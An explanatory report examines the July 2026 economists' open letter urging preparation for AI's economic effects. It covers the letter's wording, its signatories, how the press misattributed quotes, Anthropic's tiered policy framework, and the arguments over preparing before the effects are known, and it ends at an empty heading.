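# What the July 2026 economists' letter on AI asked governments and companies to do

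## What the letter says and who said the rest

"We Must Act Now: A Statement on AI's Transformation of the Economy" is an open letter that more than 200 economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers published on 13 July 2026. The signatories believe AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, and they want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare. Four economists organised the letter: Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University; Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto; Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia, then on leave at the AI company Anthropic; and Tom Cunningham of METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do.

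The letter has four sentences, as the Associated Press noted in a report on ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), and 88 words, by the count in The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see*. It names no tax, benefit, law or agency. Some of the phrases that readers associate with the letter come from a press release that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published the same day, *We Must Act Now* (2026). In that release, Korinek says, "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation." The sentence is not in the letter that the other signatories signed.

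### The four sentences

The letter, which Axios printed in full in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, opens with the statement that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years." The signatories give no probability for this and do not specify what the more powerful systems could do. They apply the ten-year period only to the technology.

In the second sentence, the signatories turn to the economy and say that such AI could bring about a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame." They don't specify how much shorter. The technology news site Silicon Canals took speed to be the main point of the comparison, and argued that it matters because schools are slow to revise what they teach, unions are slow to negotiate and governments are slow to legislate. A change that people could absorb over three generations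 might overwhelm these institutions if it came in ten years.

Economists use the term *transformative AI* for AI powerful enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The letter uses the term in its last sentence without defining it. Systems that could take over most of the work of accountants, lawyers and programmers within a few years would qualify, while a program that halves the time an accountant spends on a tax return would be useful but not transformative.

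In the third sentence, the signatories list "large-scale job displacement" as a risk and "major gains in living standards" as a benefit. *Displacement* is the loss of jobs, or of hiring, because AI does work that people did. If a bank gives its customer letters to an AI system and dismisses forty clerks, it has displaced them. Keeping the clerks but no longer recruiting school-leavers is also displacement, though it is harder to notice because nobody is sacked. Having a job that AI could partly do is different from being displaced. Silicon Canals cites a 2025 estimate by the International Labour Organization that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI; the organisation expected most of those jobs to change rather than disappear. The letter contains no forecast of how many jobs AI will destroy or create on balance, and the losses and gains described in the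 third sentence could arrive together.

The letter uses only "may" and "could" until its fourth sentence, which uses "must". The signatories are therefore arguing that the possibility of the great transformation is serious enough to prepare for, which is a weaker claim than that it is likely. Someone who gave it a one in five chance could sign without contradiction.

The letter's only demand is in its fourth sentence, which takes up 36 of the 88 words. The people who must act are "economists, policymakers and technology leaders." Economists come first, so the organisers are partly addressing their own profession. Governments appear only as "policymakers" and companies only as "technology leaders", which leaves out the banks, hospitals and retailers that will decide how to use AI on their own staff. The sentence also does not divide the work between governments and companies, so a reader cannot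 tell which tasks fall to a finance ministry and which to Google.

According to the letter, these people must "understand the economics of transformative AI" and "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that society needs. The letter gives no examples of these three things. In ordinary use, an incentive is anything that makes one choice more attractive than another, such as a tax credit. Guardrails are limits on what companies may do, and institutions are lasting organizations or systems, such as a statistics office or a system of unemployment benefits.

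The signatories want these measures to "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society." They rely on a distinction from labour economics, in which AI *complements* workers when it makes their labour more valuable and *substitutes* for them when it replaces that labour. Radiologists are a common example. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern AI, predicted that they would be gone within a few years. Hiring and salaries in radiology boomed instead, and the economics newsletter Noahpinion concludes that AI complemented the radiologists' skills.

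A single tool can have both effects on different people in the same trade. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* reports that American job postings in software development rose 15 percent after Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code in February 2025, and that senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the increase. Platformer interprets this to mean that AI now does work that junior programmers used to do, while employers want more of the experienced people who can direct it. The postings are consistent with that interpretation but do not prove it, because they do not show why employers advertised the jobs.

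AI could also achieve one half of the letter's aim without the other. If robots replaced all the packers in a warehouse and made every parcel cheaper, they might benefit society as a whole without complementing any of the packers. The signatories ask for both halves and do not rank them.

### What the organisers and others added in their own names

In the press release, each of the four organisers gave a different reason for the letter. Brynjolfsson said AI is improving much faster than economists' understanding of its effects. He saw "the greatest opportunities of our era" in that gap, and wanted AI to complement people "rather than simply imitate them" and to bring prosperity to the many. Agrawal was concerned with wealth and power. He said AI could raise living standards around the world or concentrate wealth in a few hands, depending on how people "re-architect our political and economic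 systems today." The letter does not mention the concentration of wealth or any overhaul of political systems.

Korinek argued that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, whereas AI "may give us only a few years", and so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late." This timetable is tighter than the letter's, which gives only one number, the ten years in which AI may become more powerful. Cunningham made the most modest case. He said "We are driving in the fog" and asked for a coordinated effort to bring some clarity. One can agree with him that nobody can see far ahead and still doubt Korinek's estimate of a few years.

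Two Nobel laureates commented in the same release. Michael Spence of New York University said the speed of AI's advance and the uncertainty about its effects called for an "all hands on deck" approach. Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who helped revise the letter before signing it, welcomed the call to "redirect" AI to benefit workers and society. He was blunter on the social network X, where, Axios reported, he described the industry's pursuit of artificial general intelligence as "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work," a claim the letter does not make.

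The Associated Press quoted a separate statement by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal. He said it was "highly plausible" that AI would drastically transform economies, and he wanted "collective, democratic choices, rather than letting market forces play out." The letter does not contrast democracy with markets in this way, and several signatories would probably have objected if it had.

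News reports on the first day mixed the letter with the press release. Reuters, in BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026), wrote that the statement called for deeper research and for new "policies and institutions". Those phrases come from the press release's summary; the words "research" and "policies" do not appear in the letter. Wilson (2026) placed Korinek's sentence about improvising directly under the headline *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, where it looks like the demand of all 200. Further down, however, Wilson credits the sentence to Korinek and acknowledges that the letter contains no specific proposals.

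The line about fog has also been misattributed. Lichtenberg (2026), in the *Fortune* article *We are driving in the fog*, attributed it to Korinek and presented Brynjolfsson's words from the press release as part of "today's statement." The press release attributes the line to Cunningham, as do The Next Web and The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn*. Since the Stanford lab issued the quotations, its version is the one to trust. *Top economists, AI leaders warn of rapid economic upheaval*, on the site Techstrong, went furthest from the text. It said the group urged policymakers to fund research immediately and to set up "defensive frameworks", but neither request is in the letter or the press release.

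### Who signed

According to the press release, the first signatories included sixteen Nobel laureates. Reuters, Wilson and *Almost 200 economists warn of AI-driven job displacement* (Nusca, 2026) put the number at fifteen, perhaps because they used an earlier copy of the list, which was still growing. Besides Spence and Acemoglu, the laureates included Simon Johnson, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman, Christopher Pissarides and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the US Federal Reserve. Before the end of the week, the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios.

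More than half of the original signatories were economists, SiliconANGLE reported in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI* (2026). Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, found 40 business school professors among the signatories but no serving deans. The list is politically broad. Axios placed Krugman on the left, and the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Tyler Cowen on the right. Former officials also signed, including Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary. Signatories from the technology business included former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investors Reid Hoffman and Vinod Khosla.

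Staff of the leading AI companies signed too, and SiliconANGLE counted nearly two dozen from Anthropic and OpenAI alone. The company signers included Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. All of them signed as individuals. Silicon Canals stressed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, so the letter does not oblige them to disclose how their products affect jobs, to slow a release or to pay for retraining. Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, was not on the list when The Decoder checked it.

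Korinek was closer to the industry than the other three organisers. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that he would join its economics research team (THE Journal, *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI*, 2026). By July he was head of Transformative AI Economic Studies there, according to his university (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). The press release disclosed his leave. Working at an AI company may let him see earlier than others what the systems can do, but the company also earns money by selling them and has an interest in how governments respond, so his job there doesn't settle whether he is right about the few years.

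People were most surprised to see the signatures of Acemoglu and Johnson, who had long played down predictions of mass job losses from AI. Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that there had been "a notable change in the profession", and that he still worried "we're not going to be ready for the tsunami that's coming." Acemoglu's own forecast is much more moderate. He told the *Washington Post*, in an interview published in *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim 2026), that the progress of AI agents since late 2025 had surprised him. He said AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of jobs within ten years, which he thought would be hugely disruptive on its own. But he called it unrealistic to expect AI to do 40 or 50 percent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years, which is what he understood Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to predict.

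The letter is loose enough that people who disagree that much about the size of the problem could all sign it. At least one signer, the Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz, told Guggenheim that it was too weak.

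## How specific the demands are

Kurz told Guggenheim that the letter lacked "any principle that the government should seek." His own principle would be that companies can choose how to design AI systems and should design them to augment workers. This would give legislators a direction, but it is not specific enough to draft a bill from.

### Five questions for a proposal

A concrete proposal specifies who would act, what policy instrument they would use, how large the measure would be, when it would apply, and who would pay for it. The timing may be a date or a *trigger*, meaning a measured condition, such as a given unemployment rate, that automatically starts or extends a policy.

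A specific demand, to take an invented example, would be for Congress to provide *wage insurance* in any state where unemployment passes 6 percent. Workers who lost their jobs and took worse-paid ones would receive half the difference in wages, up to $10,000 a year for two years, funded by a payroll tax. Readers could estimate the cost of this policy, whether or not they supported it, and check in five years whether Congress had adopted it.

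The signatories address three broad groups but assign no task to any particular person or office. "Incentives, guardrails, and institutions" are only categories of instrument, and the letter gives no sizes or source of money for them. It says to start "now" but sets no deadline or trigger. A government could give tax credits to firms for keeping their staff, or subsidise data centres because it believed cheap AI would help workers. In either case it could say it was building an incentive, and nobody could show that it had ignored the letter.

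On the day the letter came out, Lichtenberg called it "not a policy platform or a set of predictions." Silicon Canals listed some of the questions the letter leaves open, including how workers share in productivity gains and which protections should exist before companies deploy AI systems.

The press release is only slightly more specific. In its summary, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab asks for research, which a ministry could fund, but the lab doesn't name a funder or an amount. Korinek's "few years" is the closest thing to a deadline. Agrawal warned against relying on "institutional scaffolding" from before machines could predict well, but didn't name any part of it that he would replace. Cunningham didn't say who should coordinate the effort he wanted.

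Some readers filled in details the letter left out. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said on *AI must we act now*, a podcast from the libertarian Cato Institute, that the call to understand AI sounded like a request for research subsidies. Neither the letter nor the press release mentions money.

### What the organisers have proposed themselves

Brynjolfsson has been the most forthcoming of the four. According to Platformer, he told the *New York Times* that better data is one of his highest priorities. *Times* reporter Ben Casselman explained that different measures give conflicting results on whether AI is causing job losses, and for whom. Brynjolfsson's call for better data does not specify whether statistics offices, payroll firms or AI companies should supply it, or whether the law should require them to.

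He made broader recommendations on 5 August at a public event in Colorado. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Key Takeaways From “The American Economy in a New Era”* (2026) reports that he called steering AI towards augmenting people the most crucial step and urged policymakers to "reimagine the tax code, wage insurance, and job training programs." Wage insurance is the only specific policy instrument in that list, and the summary gives no figures for it. Reimagining the tax code could mean higher taxes on capital, lower taxes on wages, or something else. While discussing competition with China, he also recommended that American firms adopt AI faster. That might displace workers sooner, which would make the size and timing of the other measures more important.

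Agrawal has proposed a numerical target, though on a different subject. In The Peak's *Ajay Agrawal on why AI needs moonshots to work*, he recalls advising the Canadian government, as a member of a task force on AI strategy, to set "moonshots" in health care, defence, homelessness, natural resources and education. He uses the term for goals so ambitious that nobody could reach them without AI. The one for health was to cut all waiting times by 90 percent. It specifies who should act and how much should change, and patients could tell whether the government had met it. But it is a goal for using AI, and offers nothing to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

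Before the letter appeared, Korinek discussed long-term prospects and policy responses in *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England in June (Korinek, 2026). The slides carry a disclaimer that the views are his own.

The organisers do not appear to have published a second statement or a policy annex. The next item after the letter on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's news list is a revised paper, dated 12 August, on AI and the employment of young workers. The existing proposals therefore come from individual organisers, and the other signatories have not endorsed them.

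### A more detailed plan, from a company

In June 2026, a month before the letter, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States. The framework is the company's own and not the letter's programme, but the two are easy to confuse because some of the same people are connected to both. Korinek works at Anthropic, and the framework cites three papers he co-wrote, one of them with the signatory Joseph Stiglitz. Silicon Canals also found several members of Anthropic's economics team among the signatories. These connections do not commit Krugman or Cowen to anything in the framework.

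Anthropic wants governments to make some preparations whatever happens: faster statistics on AI and work, a small unit to track AI's effects sector by sector, and unemployment benefit systems that can handle a sudden rush of claims. It sorts the other measures into three tiers, depending on how bad things get. The main trigger is the unemployment rate, because people understand it and governments already measure it regularly.

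| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent, with heavy turnover beneath the headline figure | Capital accounts (investment accounts that the state opens or funds for people), wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retrain and keep staff |
| 2 | About 10 percent, as in a deep recession | Longer unemployment benefits, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out, help for the worst-hit industries |
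| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes and forms of shared ownership as possibilities to study |

Capital accounts are in the first tier, which applies when little seems wrong, because investments need years to grow. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not help someone who lost a job soon.

The first two tiers are specific about policy instruments but much less specific about their size. Wage insurance would be "capped", but Anthropic does not give the cap, the opening deposit for the capital accounts or the rate for the tax credits. The company cites American evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself through lower spending on benefits and higher income tax receipts, and suggests that the capital accounts could hold shares in AI companies. It also hedges some recommendations, writing that "we should consider" making longer unemployment benefits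 automatic, and does not give the unemployment rate at which they would begin.

The trigger of 10 percent unemployment also fails to distinguish a temporary shock, after which the labour market recovers, from a lasting fall in the demand for human work. Anthropic says the two need different responses, and that some measures suited to the first could make the second worse. A government would have to judge which one it faced, perhaps from the other signals Anthropic wants it to watch, such as wages and the share of adults in the labour force. The company sets no thresholds for those.

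Anthropic would also support regulations and incentives to "manage the pace of displacement" if disruption reached the second tier's level. These would have to cover every firm, because a firm that slowed displacement on its own would lose customers to the others. Anthropic does not say what such a regulation would require of an employer.

The third tier is even vaguer. Its starting point is unclear because "historical peaks" could mean the American unemployment rate of nearly 15 percent in April 2020 or that of about 25 percent in 1933. Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies for this scenario" and lists candidates to study, including higher capital gains taxes, a levy on AI use and a universal basic income. It says it is willing to pay its "fair share" but gives no figure. A company that would have to pay the levy has an obvious reason not to name a rate, but an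 economist with no stake in the matter would also struggle to set one for an economy unlike any on record.

### Open letters that asked for one thing

A short letter can make a specific demand. In 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Careersettler, *List of Signatories in the Letter*, 2023). The demand specified who should act, what they should do, which systems were covered and the minimum length of the pause. It needed no budget, although the laboratories would have borne the cost of the delay.

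The 2023 request for a pause was so definite that everyone could see the laboratories did not grant it. This also made its signatories easy to criticise later. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's long-time co-author, declined to sign the economists' letter, and in Geekway's *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* he wondered how many of those who signed in 2023 still think the pause would have been a good idea. The economists' call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" is too general for anyone to ask the same question about it later.

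The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the pause letter, followed it in 2025 with a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement clearly specifies the ban and the conditions for lifting it, but not how to measure those conditions or who would impose the ban.

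This comparison is a little unfair to the economists. A demand to stop has to specify only what should stop and at what threshold, whereas wage insurance needs rules on who qualifies, a rate, a cap, a duration and a tax to pay for it, which would not fit into 88 words. But the economists could have named one measure, as the other two letters did.

### Whether the vagueness matters

Noah Smith (2026), who writes the newsletter Noahpinion, made the best-known objection in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*. When a friend asked him to sign, he looked for the policies he would be recommending and found none, nor any appendix or longer manifesto. He thought signing even such a bland letter was risky, because the organisers might later publish a second statement with real policies, and few people would remember who had signed only the first. His signature would then lend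 support to proposals he had never seen.

Smith also thought he could guess what was coming. Acemoglu had written that he could not sign the initial version and helped revise it, and that he agreed most with the ending, about steering AI to complement humans. Smith inferred that Acemoglu was responsible for the ending, though Acemoglu had not said so. Smith considers steering a bad policy, but he offered to reconsider if the organisers added specifics. The economist Brad DeLong, who reposted the essay, called the objection "a very fair point."

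The second statement has not come, so exactly what Smith feared has not happened, but he was right that readers would associate the signatories with policies without waiting for one. David Henderson, in *This is something*, took the word "steer" to mean something close to government control, and was disappointed to find Cowen and another free-market economist, Alex Tabarrok, on the list. On the Cato Institute podcast, the host, Ryan Bourne, granted that the letter is vague and that its signatories probably have different ideas, but pointed out that at least two of them want regulators to approve advanced AI models before release. He and Cochrane then discussed the dangers of such a system, which the letter does not propose. A signatory who opposes licensing could fairly complain that the discussion had moved from the text to the opinions of two signatories.

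Signatories can still make their own positions clear despite the letter's vagueness. Kurz signed it and said publicly what he thought was missing. The vagueness also limits what the organisers can claim. Brynjolfsson cannot say that 200 economists support wage insurance, because the letter never mentions it.

The argument for keeping the text short is that a longer one would have lost signatories. Axios attributed the broad agreement to the statement being "tight and vague." Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI’s impact must be studied*, contrasts two signatories: Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise productivity only a little and not soon, and the Stanford economist Chad Jones, who says it could greatly accelerate growth. They would have trouble agreeing on the size of an income support scheme, or on whether the country will need one.

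Brynjolfsson told the *New York Times* that he wanted economists and policymakers to take the disruptive potential of AI more seriously, and a general text was also enough for that. Much of the effect came from who signed the letter. Dave Karpf noted in *On the strategic function of anodyne statements* that the newspaper's headline had economists and technology leaders warning of "A.I. Threats", while the letter itself was about the most anodyne document he could imagine.

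The timing was also acceptable for a general letter. House Democrats held a listening session on AI policy, with jobs on the agenda, the day after the letter came out, but Guggenheim reported that many senior Democrats preferred to hold back a bill on advanced AI until the next Congress. If the economists had drafted a law, it might have gone unused until January 2027.

The defence explains why the letter has no tax rates, but not why it has no specifics at all, because the signatories and their critics were close on some points. McAfee objected strongly to the ending, which he read as a clear commitment to regulate before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. In his rewrite, published on Geekway, he replaced it with a call to build "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively", which would fail the five questions as badly as the original does. Yet he kept the demand to understand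 the economics of AI word for word, and greeted it with "Hell yeah!" Anthropic asks for more money for statistical agencies, and Brynjolfsson puts better data near the top of his list. Cochrane would have objected, since he thinks economists are already studying little besides AI. But a sentence asking governments to fund regular surveys of how employers use AI would probably have lost the organisers few signatures, and a finance ministry could have agreed to it or refused.

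## Whether to prepare before the effects are known

A finance ministry could pay for surveys of how employers use AI and still refuse to do anything else until the results came in. Korinek's statement in the press release is an argument against waiting like that. Written out step by step, it runs:

1. AI may transform the economy within a few years.
2. The institutions that a country would need in that case take years to build.
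3. Nobody will be certain of the effects until the transformation is well under way.
4. A government that waits for certainty will therefore have its institutions ready too late.

The first premise is only a claim about what is possible, and Korinek's opponents mostly accept it. Cochrane said on the Cato Institute's podcast that he expects AI to be one of the defining technologies of the age, though he thinks productivity will rise slowly. McAfee doubts that AI will transform the economy by 2030, but in his own version of the letter, on Geekway, he wrote that its "benefits and shocks might come quickly." The third premise is also hard to dispute, because statistics always lag behind events.

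The second is more doubtful, because governments have sometimes built things fast. Watney, head of public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives examples on both sides in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. The United States created NASA and the military research agency DARPA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik, but it took eighteen years after Hiroshima to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Even NASA was built from the staff and laboratories of an aviation research agency founded in 1915.

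A legislature can pass a law in weeks, but finding people to carry it out and replacing old computer systems take longer, as Americans learned when benefit offices struggled in the pandemic. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance from the Institute for Law & AI, Winter and Bullock (2026) also expect a government to need years to recruit scarce experts and set up secure ways of testing AI systems.

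Korinek has also made a milder version of the case. In a September 2025 interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine, he recommended scenario planning, in which governments write plans for the more radical outcomes and activate the right one once they can see how AI has developed (Sablik, 2025). He wanted them to take seriously an AI company chief's warning of 20 percent unemployment within one to five years, though he admitted that nobody knew whether it would come true.

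His later work leaves the outcome just as open. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. Because the effects could be that small, drawing up a plan for later use is easier to defend than setting up and staffing a new agency now.

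### What preparation would have to save

In an invented example, a country can spend $20 billion now on better benefit systems and retraining centres. If AI displaces many workers and the country never prepares, the damage comes to $500 billion in lost earnings, illness and emergency spending. Preparing early prevents $200 billion of that damage. If the country instead waits for clear signs of trouble and then builds the same things in a hurry, again for $20 billion, it prevents only $120 billion, because much of the damage has already happened.

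| Total cost in billions of dollars (illustrative) | No shock | Shock |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 20 | 320 |
| Wait, then build in a hurry | 0 | 400 |
| Never prepare | 0 | 500 |

Let p be the probability of the shock. Preparing now costs 20 + 300p on average and never preparing costs 500p, so preparing now is cheaper if p is above 10 percent. But most opponents of the letter would respond when the effects appear, which costs 400p on average. Preparing now is cheaper than that only if p is above 20 percent.

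If the hurried version worked just as well as the early one, the cost of waiting would fall to 320p, and preparing now would not be cheaper at any probability below 1. Korinek's argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, specifically on how much worse institutions are when a government builds them late. The speed at which AI spreads matters because it affects that difference. Brad DeLong, commenting on Smith's essay, was not convinced that AI would spread through the economy in ten years rather than the thirty he considers standard since 1870. Over thirty years, a government that started late could still finish in time.

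Money and Banking, an economics blog, reports a survey in which economists gave a 14 percent probability to rapid progress in AI by 2030. This measures something slightly different from the thresholds above, but can be compared with them. The survey counted a capability only when a machine could do the work as cheaply and dependably as a person. If the shock in the example had a 14 percent chance of happening, preparing now would cost less than never preparing (62 against 70) but more than waiting (56).

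However, rapid progress in AI and a wave of displacement could each occur without the other. The economists also answered between October 2025 and February 2026, and some would probably give a higher figure now.

### Acting without knowing

Cochrane thinks the harm from acting early would far exceed the money spent on computers and training. "You must be kidding," he wrote on X, in a post that Axios quoted. He objected that policymakers would act "before they have any idea what they're doing." He was glad nobody had steered the steam engine, and said the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it.

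On the Cato Institute's podcast, he said economists who argue for regulation should document a market failure, show that a rule would fix it, and consider how the regulators themselves might fail. He said the signatories had not identified any market failure. He would rather deal with problems as they appear, as people did with aircraft. No regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps, although early aircraft were dangerous.

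He thinks some protections could even make an AI shock worse. European firms hesitate to hire because firing is expensive, and displaced workers need employers willing to hire.

Smith goes further and suggests that doing nothing may be the right economic policy. The AI that companies are building may already complement workers, in which case a large intervention could leave the average person worse off. He does want governments to act on security threats.

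A good reply to Cochrane is that policymakers can make some preparations without the knowledge they lack. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that unemployment insurance works without anyone establishing why a person lost a job. An official can process a claim without knowing whether AI, a tariff or a recession was responsible. There is also a plausible market failure, since people cannot easily buy private insurance against their occupation disappearing.

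Dynan and colleagues accept that waiting would let a government aim its policy at the effects that actually worried people. But they point to the "China shock", the loss of American manufacturing jobs to Chinese imports in the 2000s. Much of the policy discussion about it took place after the damage had become entrenched. They cite research by David Autor and others, which found that employment in the hardest-hit places generally recovered in full, but almost entirely because new people entered those labour markets. Very few of the workers who had lost their jobs shared in the recovery. A programme that began only when employment was recovering would have missed most of the people it was meant to help.

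This reply is weaker for measures that try to change the technology itself. To steer AI, officials would have to predict how businesses will use a system, and Cochrane says they lack the knowledge to do that. He can also point to low American unemployment as a reason not to rush.

### Urgency and bad law

Another critic worried less about the letter itself than about how politicians would respond to it. *A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions*, an essay in the newsletter of MTS, a live news and interview show, treats the letter as a message to politicians. The essayist predicts that they will skip the careful wording and hear only that they have to do something. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had already proposed a moratorium on data centres, and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process.

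The essayist's main example of a well-meant law with bad effects is the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016 to protect people's personal data. Legislators understood social media and online marketing fairly well by then, but according to the essay, the regulation still increased market concentration and produced many annoying pop-ups. AI is harder to understand, and opinion about it changes within weeks. The essayist recalls that Anthropic seemed certain to dominate, and two weeks later people were saying that open-source models would win. Institutions designed at either moment might not suit the next.

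The European regulation illustrates unintended effects, but it was not rushed, since the European Commission proposed it in 2012 and legislators spent four years on it. Winter and Bullock have a closer parallel in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

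Preparing is harder to justify if it involves a bad rule. If the measures in the example also prevented $80 billion of useful investment, preparing would cost $100 billion instead of $20 billion. The shock would then have to be at least 50 percent likely, up from 10 percent, for preparing to be better than doing nothing.

Watney accepts that urgency makes bad law but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that big policy changes tend to follow crises, and that nobody can choose when a crisis comes. If legislators have no well-tested ideas ready, they will pick from "panic, symbolic legislation, industry-written rules" and whatever else is available. On this view, the best time to draft and test proposals is now, before a crisis, though the argument doesn't require anyone to pass them yet. The essayist might well agree, having written approvingly of the letter's call to understand AI first.

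### Measures for more than one future

Dynan, a former chief economist at the US Treasury, and colleagues looked for policies by working through four possible futures. For each one, they started from the next thirty years of projections by the Congressional Budget Office, which makes the official budget projections, and added further effects of AI. Elmendorf, one of the colleagues, is a former director of that office.

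| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on jobs | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising tide | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | About 135% of GDP |
| More inequality | 0.5 points | None | Top fifth | About 125% |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment up 1 point, participation in the labour force down 1 | Top fifth | About 125% |
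| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment up 2 points, participation down 4 | Owners of capital in the top fifth | About 125% |

The debt levels come from Dynan's interview in Harvard Griffin GSAS's *How AI Might Impact the Economy*, and compare with a projected 175 percent if AI has no further effect. They assume that Congress leaves taxes and benefits unchanged. Most of the improvement would come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already being paid, for instance, rise with prices rather than wages. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly an illusion, because past Congresses have kept most categories of spending roughly stable as a share of GDP.

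They decline to assign probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out some possible futures, including one in which AI has only small effects and one in which it helps lower earners most. The third scenario affects about 3 million people at any one time. That is larger than the China shock, in which manufacturing lost between 1.5 and 2 million jobs to Chinese imports from 2000 to 2007.

Even the fourth scenario is much milder than the 20 percent unemployment that Korinek wanted governments to plan for. Its job losses come at a moderate pace, and Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that faster change would be more disruptive. Their work can therefore help a government find measures that work in several possible futures, but it is not evidence that AI will leave only a few years to adapt.

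One of their suggestions is a small, modernised version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. It would be useful even if AI fell short of expectations, because trade and older kinds of technology will keep displacing workers. If AI did cause heavy job losses, the government could expand a programme that already had staff and rules.

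The other suggestion is for the government to start buying modest amounts of company shares through a public fund. The argument for starting early is that if AI makes the owners of capital much richer, they may become politically powerful enough to block later attempts to share the gains.

Dynan and colleagues compare these policies to insurance, which people pay for even when nothing goes wrong. They think the costs "might not be large" but did not estimate them. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, calls the policies "no regret", which is too generous. A government that borrowed to buy shares just before the market fell would regret it, though less if it had bought few.

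Other measures in the same paper make sense only if a particular scenario comes true. In the fourth scenario, where jobs stay scarce permanently, the government might lower the age for full Social Security pensions so that older workers make room for younger ones. If jobs did not become scarce, the lower age would encourage people to stop working in an ageing country that has spent decades persuading them to retire later.

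Doing nothing can also depend on a guess about AI's effects. On the Cato Institute's podcast, Bourne worried that Congress might ignore the national debt in the hope that AI would bring enough growth to pay for it. Debt ends up higher than it is today in all four scenarios.

Congress could prepare without spending much in advance by passing a law that takes effect only when an economic measure reaches a set level, but it would have to choose that measure carefully. The Windfall Trust argues that the unemployment rate, Anthropic's main trigger, would be slow to show disruption from AI, because many of the people affected would leave the labour force or never get a first job. A law tied to that rate could fail to take effect even while young people were unable to find work.

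### Keeping options open

Winter and Bullock make a more general case for preparing for several futures. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation of AI for now while building the capacity to regulate it competently later. Like Korinek, they assume that transformative AI is a real possibility and that institutions take years to build. They add that nobody knows what such systems will do, and that governments will have to oversee them in some way because of their military uses.

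Their essay is mainly about public safety and national security and has no plan for displaced workers, but its method could apply to them too. A government can gather information and hire people who understand it without committing to a particular rule. It can also write conditional rules, which work like triggers. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, endorsed all of the essay's recommendations in his newsletter, Import AI.

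Winter and Bullock are willing to spend almost any amount of public money on preparation. Even if a measure had a 95 percent chance of being wasted, they argue, the remaining 5 percent would justify it "a thousand times over", given what is at stake. But a 5 percent chance justifies a measure only if it would save at least twenty times its cost if it is needed. The preparation in the invented example would save only ten times its cost.

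Cheaper measures pass the test more easily. Watney says running a capable Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that evaluates AI models, would cost about $84 million a year. At those odds, a year's funding would be worthwhile if it prevented $1.7 billion of harm. A national retraining programme would have to prevent far more harm to justify its cost.

Winter and Bullock acknowledge the danger that a government with new powers will look for reasons to use them and see problems that don't exist. They answer that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that collecting information gives officials little power to abuse. In a shorter piece, Bullock (2026) admits that he can't promise the powers will never be misused. He adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, AI companies may prefer a government that can regulate in a targeted way.

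### How far McAfee's version differs in practice

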